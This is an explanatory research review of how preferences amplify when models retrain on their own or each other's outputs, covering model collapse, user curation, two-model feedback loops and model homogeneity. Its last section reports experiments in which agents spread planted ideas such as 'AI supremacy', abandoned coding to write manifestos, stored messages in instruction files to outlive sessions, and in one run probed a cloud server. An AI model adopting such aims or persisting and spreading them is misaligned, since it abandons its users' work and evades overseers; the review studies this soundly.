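The researchers then planted a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding "Turn off the screen after the experiment" to the instructions. This slightly raised the initial probability of rules in which the screen never turned on the light. They tested six strengths of this bias. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the true rule, five of the six biases grew until the model was practically certain of the biased rule.

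In a second experiment, which had no explicit rule, the model invented acronyms. It started from 20 examples, 2 to 10 of which spelled common words. After repeated rounds of learning from its own examples, 44 to 98 percent of its new acronyms spelled common words. In both experiments, the models learned only from examples in their prompts, and their parameters never changed.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the theory with fine-tuning in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. Model collapse is the gradual decline of models that train on their own outputs, in which rare outputs disappear and the rest become more alike. Chance alone can cause some of this. If a model produces a phrase in 0.1 percent of its outputs and the next model trains on 1,000 of them, there is a 37 percent chance that none of those 1,000 contains the phrase. If that happens, a model that only copied frequencies could never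 recover it.

The team fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models over ten generations. Each generation generated 50,000 passages to train the next. The researchers started every generation from the same pretrained model, so all generations had the same prior and only text passed from one to the next.

Much of what happened fits the simple theory. In Llama's text, variety among the rarest quarter of sentence constructions fell to 32 percent of its original level, while variety among the most common quarter fell only to 88 percent. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43 percent. By the third generation the model was writing "wringed" for "wrung", but it mostly kept "went".

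Guo and colleagues scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, whereas simple amplification would predict a steady change in one direction. Their explanation is that copying favours text that is easy to learn, which at first removes irregularities but later also removes distinctions that a reader needs.

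The early rise might instead have come from cleaning up noisy text. To check, the team started another line from artificial text that was already fully regular. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33, so the evidence against this explanation is a rise of only 0.02. The two lines did end close together, as we would expect if the shared prior determines the endpoint.

Keeping a random 70 percent of the passages made no difference. When a larger Llama model kept the 70 percent that worked best for answering questions, checking consistency and writing summaries, the score was still 0.48 after ten generations. A judge from a different model family confirmed the effect. But part of the decline may have occurred because the models left out the least probable tokens at each step when generating text, which removes rare wording in every generation even if the learning is perfect.

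Wang (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, studied something closer to a preference than the grammar Guo and colleagues measured. As GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained on its own text, its continuations of sentences about politics became steadily more right-leaning. Three methods of limiting model collapse didn't stop this, and different sets of neurons seemed to be responsible for the bias and the collapse. A developer who keeps a line's writing varied and fluent may therefore still see its leanings grow. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) interprets such drift as text coming to suit models' preferences instead of people's.

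All of this assumes that the prior stays the same throughout a model line, but it changes if the developer adopts a new base model partway through. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes earlier work in which learners with different biases took turns in one chain, and the stronger biases tended to prevail.

### Selection by users

People usually choose which outputs to keep. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset consists of such picks, and developers can train new models on it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed what this curation does over many rounds of retraining.

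In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks output x with a probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) is how much the user likes it. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next model trains only on the picks and, by assumption, learns their distribution perfectly. It therefore produces x with probability

p_next(x) = p(x) · average of [K e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + S)]

where S is the sum of e^r over the other K − 1 outputs. When K is large, S is close to K times the average of e^r over all the model's outputs, and the formula simplifies to

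p_next(x) = p(x) · e^(r(x)) / average of e^r

So each round multiplies an output's probability by e^(r(x)) and rescales.

If 10 percent of an assistant's recommendations are for Brand A, and users like these more by ln 2, or about 0.69, the odds of Brand A start at 1 to 9 and double every round. Choosing between only two outputs at a time gives the same result more slowly:

| Rounds of retraining | Share of Brand A, many candidates | Share of Brand A, two candidates |
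|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 13% |
| 3 | 47% | 21% |
| 5 | 78% | 34% |
| 10 | 99% | 73% |

With many candidates per round, t rounds multiply the original probability of each output x by e^(t·r(x)) before rescaling, which gives the optimum for reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. Ten rounds therefore shift the model as far as reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, even though nobody has trained a reward model and the assistant has never received a score.

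Each round of selection raises the average of e^r until all remaining outputs are equally popular. With many candidates, the increase equals the variance of e^r divided by its current average. In the example, the variance is 0.09, so the first round raises the average from 1.1 to 1.18. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the line converges to the first model's most popular outputs, in their original proportions, and that all other outputs disappear. Selection can't add an output that the first model would never have produced.

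One experiment used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and a simulated user kept 2,500, on which the model was then retrained. When the user preferred images that a classifier recognised as planes, the model ended up producing almost only planes.

In another run, the user liked any image that the classifier labelled with confidence, whatever the class. The ten classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A selector can therefore give a model line an unintended preference if the trait it rewards is more common in one type of output.

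### Fixed real data as an anchor

Mixing in the same real data every round limits how far a preference can grow. Suppose that half of each training set is real conversations in which Brand A has a 10 percent share, and the other half is curated outputs. The share p of Brand A stops changing when

p = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 2p/(1 + p)

which gives p = 0.25. The real data pull the share down by as much as the users' choices push it up. A line that had already reached 99 percent would also fall back to 25 percent.

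Real data therefore limit the users' influence without removing it. In Ferbach and colleagues' image experiment, training on a mixture with one third curated images kept the ten classes roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model line can move from the real data, but only if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs a user chooses among. With four pictures to choose from, that is less than 25 percent.

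### Models that score their own outputs

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several responses, scores them and trains on the results, and the retrained model then repeats the process. Training can therefore change how the model scores responses as well as what it writes. Like the judges that favour outputs from models like themselves, the model may give high scores to whatever it would have written anyway.

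Suppose a model scores each answer at half the logarithm of the probability it currently gives that answer. In Ferbach and colleagues' formula, the new probability is then proportional to p^1.5, so each round raises the odds between two answers to the power 1.5. If one answer starts at 60 percent and the other at 40, the first reaches 96 percent after five rounds. If the original model scores the answers in every round, the gap between the scores stays fixed and the first answer reaches only 81 percent. In both cases, the answer that started ahead gains probability, regardless of its quality.

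Real models don't score answers only by familiarity, and they can catch some of their own mistakes. Ren and colleagues tested this in their experiment with the light. At the end of each generation, the model checked whether its rule explained the original eight examples, either on its own or with a program that gave the correct result. Three models, two versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, completed every condition:

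| Check in each generation | Examples the final rule explained, out of 8 | Runs that ended with the planted bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 to 6.4 | 70 to 90% |
| By the model itself | 6.6 to 7.0 | 40 to 95% |
| By an external program | 7.4 to 7.7 | 80 to 100% |

Self-checking improved accuracy, though less than the external program did. Neither check reliably removed the planted bias, because a rule with the bias and a rule without it could both fit all eight examples. With the external check, the bias remained in at least as many runs as with no check. Anything in the prior that a check doesn't test for can keep growing.

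The researchers also trained a Llama 2 model with repeated rounds of DPO. In each round, the model wrote several responses, a separate language model ranked them for helpfulness, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers. The responses grew much longer than those from ordinary reinforcement learning with human feedback. Asking the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth without making the responses much less helpful, but a stronger preference for brevity did make them less helpful. Because the model didn't judge its own responses, the experiment shows a judge's bias building up over rounds but doesn't show how much worse self-scoring would be.

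### When outputs change what people want

Ferbach and colleagues assume that users' preferences never change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, drop this assumption, citing evidence that biased writing assistants can shift their users' opinions. They use a set of numbers to describe how much users value each feature of an output. After every round, these numbers move part of the way towards the average features of the generative model's new outputs.

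Retraining a model on its own selected outputs can create a preference where there was none. Suppose users start out indifferent between two brands, and an assistant recommends Brand A 55 percent of the time. Each round multiplies the odds that the assistant recommends Brand A by e^(2u), where u is the users' leaning towards it. The leaning then moves halfway towards the gap between the brands' shares. In the first round, users have no leaning, so Brand A's share stays at 55 percent, but the gap of 0.10 gives them a leaning of 0.05. That leaning raises the share to 57 percent in the second round, and by the end of the seventh it is 97 percent. If the assistant had started by recommending Brand A 45 percent of the time, Brand B would have reached 97 percent instead.

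Wei and colleagues prove that without real data, every type of output has a stable point at which the model produces only that type and users value exactly its features. A system that starts close enough to one of these points converges to it, provided no other type has the same features. With enough real data, there is only one stable point, and the system converges to it wherever it starts.

Their main experiment again used a CIFAR-10 image generator, with simulated users and 20 rounds of retraining. When users initially preferred planes, the share of planes rose from about 10 to over 95 percent. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to make up most of the images. When real images made up 90 percent of the training data in each round, every class stayed near 10 percent in both cases.

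This is weaker evidence for the new part of the theory than it looks. The users' preferences moved only 1 percent of the way towards the model's outputs in each round, so after 20 rounds their original preferences still had at least 82 percent of the weight. Users with a fixed preference for planes would also have produced a model that drew planes, as in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment. A better test would start with users who had no preference and see whether small differences between models lead to different winners.

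The proof by Wei and colleagues about real data also doesn't cover their experiment. At the experiment's settings, the proof's condition holds only if synthetic images make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training set, but the runs used 10 percent. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the stability they observed.

The choice of real data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8 percent of the output while users initially preferred planes. When half the training data were real images spread evenly over the ten classes, each of the four got only 5.9 to 7.7 percent. When only a third of the data were real but the researchers chose the mixture for this purpose, all four stayed above 8 percent.

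### Frequent outputs and objectives

These formulas predict how often a type of output appears, not what the model's objective is. The CIFAR-10 generators took no requests, so a 95 percent share of planes doesn't show what such a model would draw if asked for a cat. An assistant's share of Brand A recommendations could also rise because people who want Brand A save more of their conversations, which then supply more of the training data. Its answer to a customer with no favourite might not change. To measure a preference, a researcher has to give every generation of the model the same requests.

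Even if the assistant has a preference that holds for each request, it may not be aiming to please the people who select its outputs. As with El and Zou's sales pitches, it may have learned to please its audience, or it may have learned only to copy the outputs that were selected, in this case by recommending Brand A more often. Telling it that the next user dislikes Brand A would help distinguish the two.

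Repeated retraining may make the objective of pleasing users harder to separate from that of favouring Brand A. The two lead to different behaviour only in conversations where the user prefers another brand. When the model writes whole conversations for its successor, such cases become rarer as Brand A becomes more dominant in them.

None of these experiments shows a model pursuing a goal, since no model had to give up anything for the favoured output. Wang's sentence continuations are closest to stated preferences. The longer answers in Ren and colleagues' DPO runs may be a behavioural disposition, but the researchers measured them on the same kind of request used in training.

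If a model line's outputs also change users' preferences, their approval becomes poor evidence that the line has kept the objective people first wanted. In the example with two brands, users end up satisfied with whichever brand had the early lead. A model that scores itself has the same problem, because its judgements can drift along with its answers. Comparing each generation with the first users' recorded choices, or with scores from the first model, would at least reveal the drift.

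By then the shift may be hard to reverse. In the example from Ferbach and colleagues' model, Brand A has 99 percent of recommendations after ten rounds. If users' tastes reversed at that point, another ten rounds would bring it back to 10 percent. After twenty rounds without a reversal, the odds that a recommendation is for Brand A are about 117,000 to 1. A training set of 5,000 recommendations would then most likely contain none for any other brand, leaving users nothing else to select.

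## Several models trained on each other's outputs

Successive versions of a model rarely train only on their own outputs. Web pages, shared datasets and distillation also bring in text from other developers' models, whose users may want something different. When a model's versions train only on their own outputs, including more of the outputs that users pick moves the model towards what those users like, but it can move the model away from this if a second model is part of the loop.

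### Two models in one loop

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models that retrain repeatedly. Each training set mixes real data from a fixed source, unselected model outputs, and outputs picked by users, who choose in the same way as in Ferbach and colleagues' analysis. The developer fixes the share of each kind of data and how much of the generated data comes from the other model.

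For example, a shopping assistant might train on 1,000 conversations in each round: 500 real ones, 200 unselected outputs and 300 selected outputs. If a competitor's assistant generated 20 percent of each group of outputs, it wrote 40 of the unselected ones and 60 of the selected ones.

The two models can update at the same time, with each training on outputs from the other's previous version. They can also take turns, with the second model training on outputs from the first model's new version. In both cases, the pair is at a stable point when each model is already the best fit to the data the two produce, because retraining then changes neither.

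### When the pair settles

Whether the pair reaches a stable point depends on how much each model changes when its training data change. Let s₁ be an upper limit on how far the first model's next parameters can move when the pair's current parameters move by one unit, and let s₂ be the same limit for the second model. Each limit equals Lε/γ, where ε measures how far the training data shift when the parameters change, L measures how sensitive the gradient of the loss is to that shift, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

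Zhang and colleagues prove that the pair converges, whatever the order of updates, if κ < 1. Written in terms of s₁ and s₂, their formula is

κ = the largest of (2s₁ + s₂)/(1 − s₁), (s₁ + 2s₂)/(1 − s₂) and s₁ + s₂

Each round reduces the distance to the stable point to at most κ times what it was. If s₁ and s₂ are both 0.1, κ is 0.3/0.9, or one third. After five rounds, at most 1/243 of the original distance remains. The condition is equivalent to 3s₁ + s₂ < 1 and s₁ + 3s₂ < 1, so two equally reactive models must each have a limit below 1/4.

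Real data don't change when the models do, so including them lowers ε and makes convergence easier. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if real data make up a large enough share of both training sets, the pair has only one stable point and reaches it from any start. Above that threshold, the gap between each model's alignment and the alignment it would get from real data alone is at most proportional to the synthetic share.

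The theorem's limit on synthetic data can be very strict. If users choose among four outputs, the models update synchronously and every other constant in the proof is 1, synthetic data must stay below 1/19 of each training set, or about 5 percent. The experiments used at least 50 percent and some still converged, so staying below the limit is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

### Why more curation can backfire

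Zhang and colleagues define a model's alignment as the average reward its outputs earn on a fixed set of test inputs, where the reward reflects what that model's users like. They then ask how alignment at the stable point changes when the first model's developer adds more picks to its training set, raising the picks' share λ.

Let h be the direction in which the picks alone would push the first model's parameters, and let g₁ and g₂ be the directions that raise each model's alignment fastest. The results are

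change in the first model's alignment per unit of λ = g₁ · S₁h / (1 − λ)

change in the second model's alignment per unit of λ = g₂ · S₂Ch / (1 − λ)

The matrix C converts a push on the first model into a push on the second. S₁ and S₂ convert a push on each model into the movement of its stable point, including the effects that pass back and forth between the models. Dividing by 1 − λ is necessary because adding picks also reduces the share of everything else.

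In an isolated model whose picks directly serve its alignment, h and g₁ point the same way and more curation helps. In a pair, more curation can hurt. Some of the first model's picks may come from the second model and push the first in the wrong direction from the start. Or the picks may push it in a helpful direction, with a positive g₁ · h, but the loop reverses the effect.

The second case is easiest to see in a linear system:

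θ_next = W₁φ + λa

φ_next = W₂θ

Here θ and φ are lists of features of the two models' outputs, a is the shift that curation causes, and W₁ and W₂ describe how each model responds to the other. At the stable point,

θ* = λ(a + W₁W₂a + (W₁W₂)²a + …)

The first term is the direct push, and each later term is the same push after another trip through both models. With only one feature, a loop that converges can strengthen or weaken the push but can't reverse it. The total is 2λa if each trip multiplies the push by 0.5, and about 0.67λa if the multiplier is −0.5.

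With two features, it can reverse. Suppose we describe a shopping assistant's answers by their friendliness and length, each measured from a neutral level of zero. The assistant trains on a second model's answers, and a share λ of these are picks. Users pick friendly, short answers, which score 1 higher on friendliness and 1.5 lower on length than the rest, so

θ_next = φ + λa, with a = (1, −1.5)

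The second model trains on the assistant's answers but ties the two features together, perhaps because friendly answers are usually long in the rest of its data:

φ_next = Wθ, with W = [[0.3, 0.6], [0.6, 0.3]]

The second model's friendliness is 0.3 times the assistant's friendliness plus 0.6 times the assistant's length. If the assistant's alignment is its friendliness, the direct effect of curation is +λ. But after one pass through the second model, the effect on friendliness is 0.3 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.5, or −0.6, because the second model turns shorter answers into less friendly ones.

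If the models alternate and both start at zero, the assistant's friendliness changes as follows:

| Times the assistant has retrained | Friendliness, as a multiple of λ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 5 | −0.06 |
| 10 | −0.67 |
| 20 | −1.23 |
| Stable point | −1.54 |

To check the last row, we can solve θ = Wθ + λa:

θ* = λ/0.13 × [[0.7, 0.6], [0.6, 0.7]] × (1, −1.5) = λ(−1.54, −3.46)

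The reversal happens because W multiplies by 0.9 any change that moves both features equally, and by −0.3 any change that moves them by equal amounts in opposite directions. The push a combines the two kinds of change: −0.25 on both features, plus 1.25 on friendliness and −1.25 on length. Over all the trips, the shared part grows to −0.25/(1 − 0.9), or −2.5, while the opposing part shrinks to 1.25/(1 + 0.3), or 0.96. The total change in friendliness is therefore −1.54, because the loop amplified the small fall in the features' average and shrank the difference users wanted between them.

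The second model's friendliness is even lower at the stable point, at −2.54λ. A developer who tested the assistant only after its first few updates would conclude that curation had helped.

Real data can prevent the reversal. Suppose part of the assistant's training set is real conversations, in which both features average zero, and the picks still add λa. The later trips are then weaker. If one sixth of the set is real, the effect on friendliness at the stable point is exactly zero. With a larger share the effect is positive, and at one half it is +0.63λ.

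### Where the proof stops

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a model that writes captions and a model that draws images. They set a = (1, −1), leave W₁ without any effect of its own, and use

W₂ = 1/7 × [[−9, 6], [6, 3]]

At the fixed point, alignment is −0.5λ, although curation alone would push it up. But W₂ has an eigenvalue of about −1.64, so in one direction each trip round the loop multiplies any deviation from the fixed point by 1.64 and flips its sign. After ten trips, the deviation would be about 140 times as large, so repeated retraining would not reach the fixed point unless it started in exactly the right place.

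The paper doesn't calculate how much room κ < 1 leaves for this kind of reversal, but we can check it in the linear family. With the paper's quadratic loss, L and γ are both 1, so s₁ and s₂ are the most that W₁ and W₂ can stretch any change. Under 3s₁ + s₂ < 1 and s₁ + 3s₂ < 1, the product s₁s₂ is always below 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. Each trip therefore shrinks a push to less than a sixteenth of its length, and all the later trips together add less than

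1/16 + 1/256 + … = 1/15

of the original push. They can reverse its effect on alignment only if less than 1/15 of the push was in the direction of alignment to begin with. The cosine of the angle between the two directions must then be below 1/15, which means they are more than 86 degrees apart. Within the region that the theorem covers, the loop can reverse only a push that was almost irrelevant to alignment.

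In the example with friendly answers, the cosine is 0.55. That system converges, because no eigenvalue of W is larger than 0.9 in size, but with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.9 it is far from satisfying κ < 1. Measuring the second model's features in different units wouldn't change this, since the product s₁s₂ would still be 0.9. Strong reversals can therefore occur in pairs that converge, but the paper's convergence theorem doesn't cover those pairs.

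Zhang and colleagues also give a condition under which more curation is certain to help. The cosine between the direction in which the picks push and the alignment direction must exceed a threshold, which is higher the more unevenly the loop stretches different directions. The threshold is 0.997 for their caption example and almost the same for the friendly answers. The picks would have to push within about 4 degrees of the alignment direction, which a developer could hardly guarantee.

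### Three experiments

The researchers first checked their formulas in a 100-round simulation of a system with 24 features in 12 pairs. The first model copied the second model's output and added the effect of curation. The second model rotated each pair of the first model's features by an angle between −80 and 85 degrees and shrank it by an amount that depended on the coupling strength.

With λ at 0.4, the picks pushed both models in a helpful direction at every coupling strength. At a strength of 0.2, slightly more curation for the first model improved both models' alignment, but at 0.9 it improved the first model's and reduced the second's. Within individual pairs of features, the loop could strengthen, weaken or reverse either effect. This system also doesn't satisfy κ < 1, since s₁ is 1. It still converges because each trip around the loop shrinks every change to at most 95 percent of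 its size.

The second experiment used two image generators trained on CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures used in the single-model experiments. Instead of users, a formula rewarded the first model for warm colours and the second for cool ones. In each round, both models trained on 4,000 real images and 4,000 picks. The researchers then added 2,000 picks for the first model, which raised the share of picks from 50 to 60 percent, and compared the models after 54 rounds.

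When at most 30 percent of the first model's picks came from the second model, the extra curation made the first model's images warmer, as intended. When the share was higher, extra curation could reduce the first model's alignment, and in the setting where it did, the second model's alignment improved. A likely reason is that many of the extra picks came from the second model, which leaned towards cool colours. These picks made the first model's images cooler, and the second model then received those cooler images. This reversal is simpler than the one with friendly answers, because the added data were themselves skewed towards the wrong colours.

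In the most strongly coupled setting, the first model took 70 percent of its selected images from the second, and the second took 80 percent from the first. The colours of their images swung back and forth in early rounds, then settled near those of real images. Neither model received much reward, and extra curation made little difference. When the models were less strongly coupled, many of their images became blurs of almost a single colour, because the reward formula favoured such images.

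These generators received the same class labels in every test, so the experiment measures how their response to a fixed request changed, not just which requests were common. But the test requests were of the same kind as those in training, so the experiment did not test whether the generators have a lasting preference for warm colours in other situations.

The third experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. One learned to summarise long news articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. Each trained only on the other's data, with no real data. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, but each model's score on the other task's inputs improved under its own reward formula. The summariser had become better at shortening short texts, which its usual test didn't include.

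Zhang and colleagues call this preference domain mismatch. Because of it, a developer who tests only the intended use can miss another model's influence. If a shopping assistant trains on a competitor's conversations about holidays, its advice on shoes may stay the same while its advice on hotels changes.

### Larger networks of models

When more than two models train on each other's outputs, the risk of collapse depends on which models learn from which. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its outputs. Real data sources and models that no longer update are stable because they don't train on anything. A model is at risk of collapse if it learns, directly or through other models, from models that can't be traced back along the arrows to a stable source.

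In one example, one model trains only on its own outputs, and a second trains on the first model's outputs and on a stable source. Both collapse, the second because the first model's errors keep entering its training data. A third model avoids collapse by training only on the outputs of stable sources, and a fourth avoids it by training only on the third's outputs. A model can therefore avoid collapse with only an indirect supply of reliable data, but even a direct supply doesn't protect a model that also learns from an unstable one.

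*Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments with image generators and models that process both images and text. Adding models to the loop could worsen the collapse, unless the added models were frozen and had been pretrained on human-made data.

Wu and colleagues prove their results for linear regression and a broad class of statistical estimators. They assume that all the models try to learn the same target, so their results concern how accurately each model learns it, not which model's preferences prevail. They describe an earlier analysis, *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), in which every model learns from all the others. Its results suggest that such training can make models better and more alike.

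### From small loops to the web

Real developers don't retrain in regular rounds with fixed shares of data. They often can't tell which model wrote a web page, and old pages stay online, so a new model may train on text from many generations at once. The convergence theorem also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction, which isn't true of large neural networks.

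In the linear example, the second model can reverse the effect of curation on the first only if the first also trains on the second's outputs. When a company distils a competitor's model, this happens only if the competitor later trains on the student's text. Otherwise W₁ is zero and the reversal can't occur, though the student can still end up with preferences that neither company's users wanted. Since traits can pass between model families through ordinary text, the student could influence the competitor's model through text on the web, but nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

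Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that S₁, S₂ and C are hard to estimate for large models. They suggest changing the curation share slightly and measuring how both models respond. A company could do this with its own models, but it would need a competitor's cooperation to test the effect on the competitor's model. Their most realistic example of conflicting preferences is news outlets with different political audiences, all using AI to summarise and rewrite stories that later models may train on.

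### Are developers' models growing alike?

If developers' models learn from each other on a large scale, we might expect them to become more similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models' answers to the same open-ended questions were already very close. The average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 71 to 82 percent, based on comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model uses to represent a text's meaning.

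Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the comparison was too easy. The baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, but any two answers to the same question tend to be more alike because they share a topic. They conclude only that the published evidence fails to establish that models lack diversity, not that models are diverse.

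A trend over time is harder to explain this way, because the questions stay the same. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, 2026) gave the same prompts to 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared only models from different providers that came out at around the same time. On a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 requests from real users, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each with a different selection of models, and the trend was downward every time.

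However, the result depends on how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 measures to compare answers from 15 open models, which came from five families and were released between 2024 and 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10 percent, in line with the other study. But the answers moved 9.6 percent further apart on a measure that matched them sentence by sentence, and this measure agreed better with people's judgements of shared meaning.

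| Feature of the answers | Change in the difference between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning, by embedding | −10.0% |
| Information, matched by sentence | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Standard closing phrases | +169.0% |

The models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the difference between them changed clearly. Repeated answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed clearly. The models increasingly cover broadly the same content and organise it in similar ways, but each has a more consistent style of its own.

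Neither study identifies the cause. Patel and colleagues note that their analysis can't account for distillation, shared training data or common training methods. Qiu and colleagues found evidence that common methods matter. They followed two training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and measured the embedding distance between the pipelines' models after each stage. The distance fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO, and then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Models can therefore grow closer in general meaning during preference training, whether or not they learn from each other's text.

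These studies also don't measure what models prefer. Two assistants could describe shoes in nearly the same words but recommend different brands, or write very differently but both always recommend Brand A. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found a preference that all 20 of their models shared, but they measured it at only one point in time, so their result doesn't show a trend or a cause.

Testing for mutual influence would require giving successive models from each developer the same choices, as those researchers did, and tracking when a new preference appears. If one company's model starts to favour Brand A and other companies' models follow only after its text has spread, that would suggest they learned from it. Training a control model on the same data without that company's text could show whether the text or some other change at the time caused the preference.

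## Messages between running agents and their return as training data

Agents also influence each other while they run, without any training. A shopping assistant may favour Brand A because a seller's agent praised it, but this preference lasts only as long as the assistant can read the message. The preference becomes part of a model only if someone later trains a model on what the assistant wrote. Researchers have mostly tested the influence of messages and the effects of training on agents' outputs separately.

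### Conventions in groups of identical agents

A group of agents can develop a preference that none of them has alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its last five interactions, and its prompt didn't mention a wider group.

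Groups built on each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama) each settled on a single letter. Groups of up to 200 agents did the same. However, groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when individual agents had no measurable preference for them.

A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this can happen. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By its third interaction, the figure was 56.3 percent. The increase came from how agents reacted to failure. After failing to match its partner twice, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M in 85 percent of cases, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 percent. M therefore became slightly more common, which made it more likely to succeed. The group then moved towards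 M, which testing one agent at a time with no history would not have shown.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the letter the group had not adopted. The number needed to convert everyone else depended on the model and the letter. In a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, one such agent (2 percent) was enough to overturn the weaker convention. One convention among Llama 2 agents held until these agents made up 67 percent of the group.

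The agents always earned points by matching their partner, so the letter they chose was a strategy and not a new objective. Their preference for that letter existed only in their records of past interactions, since an agent with an empty record chooses almost evenly among the letters.

### Ideas that agents pass on

Other experiments test whether agents take up an aim that has nothing to do with their task. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. In the first setting, six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns each. Five of them could edit files, run commands, message each other and keep notes in a private memory file. The sixth could only send messages, and its system prompt gave it an idea and the aim of spreading it. The researchers used an automated search to find prompts that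 spread well.

The ideas included concern for whales, concern for AI welfare, the dominance of one country, and "AI supremacy", meaning the liberation of AI systems and their dominance over people. Near the end of each run, the software warned the agents that it was about to wipe their context and gave them a last chance to write in their memory files. A judge model then scored each file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as having adopted the idea only if its file scored 3, which required clear advocacy.

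DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash agents adopted AI supremacy in some runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 agents did not. The benign ideas spread more widely than AI supremacy did. When the sixth agent could message only one other agent, few of the rest adopted the idea, because that agent seldom passed it on.

Gemini agents that adopted AI supremacy stopped coding, wrote manifestos and created scripts to keep their message in place. They often discussed converting or excluding agents that hadn't joined, and some of these discussions were between agents that had started the run with ordinary instructions. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 runs an agent went as far as probing the cloud server's settings.

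The agents dropped their assigned work and followed a new aim over many turns, which resembles pursuing a goal. But they lost no reward by doing so, and the messages presented the new aim as their real work, so they may have been following what looked like instructions. They may also have been playing a role, since much of what they wrote reads like science fiction. The researchers found that language models tend to use this style when asked to write ideas that spread, and that removing it made the harmful ideas spread less well on average.

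### Memory files and repeated transmission

The second setting in *Mind Viruses* tested whether an idea could survive the end of a conversation. Each agent had a memory file and an instruction file, which it could edit and which the software inserted into its system prompt at the start of every session. An agent carrying the idea met one new agent, and each had ten turns. The software then erased the conversation but kept each agent's files. If the new agent had taken up the idea, it went on to meet others, for up to ten steps.

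Some ideas stayed largely intact, but others changed as agents retold them. A message about AI rights lost its claims about rights and kept only its language about a chain of minds. A message about American dominance turned into one about the computer systems the agents ran on. The altered messages kept spreading about as well as before, so frequent transmission doesn't show that the original aim has survived.

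Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested messages that asked agents to take an action, ranging from writing an advertisement into a file to deleting a user's files. Where an agent stored the message strongly affected what happened at its next meeting:

| Where the agent stored the message | Share of carriers | Next agent took it up | Carrier didn't pass it on | Next agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
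| Instruction file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

A message spreads through a large network if each agent carrying it passes it to more than one new agent on average. If an agent passes the message on with probability p at each meeting, it needs more than 1/p meetings. This threshold is about two meetings for messages in the instruction file and six for messages in another file, which agents often overlooked when they started a new session.

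Susceptibility varied between models in ways that general ability doesn't explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on the action messages even when the researchers had put them in its instruction file. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy, adopted the action messages about as often as Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with no task or defined identity were the most susceptible. A short warning about ideas that spread themselves stopped transmission completely, and some warned agents persuaded the agent carrying the message to delete it.

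The settings favoured transmission because the software connected the agents directly and gave them little else to do. When the researchers built a small social network instead, their search found no message that spread through posts alone. They also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such messages but no evidence of a very successful one. They describe the threat as real but currently limited.

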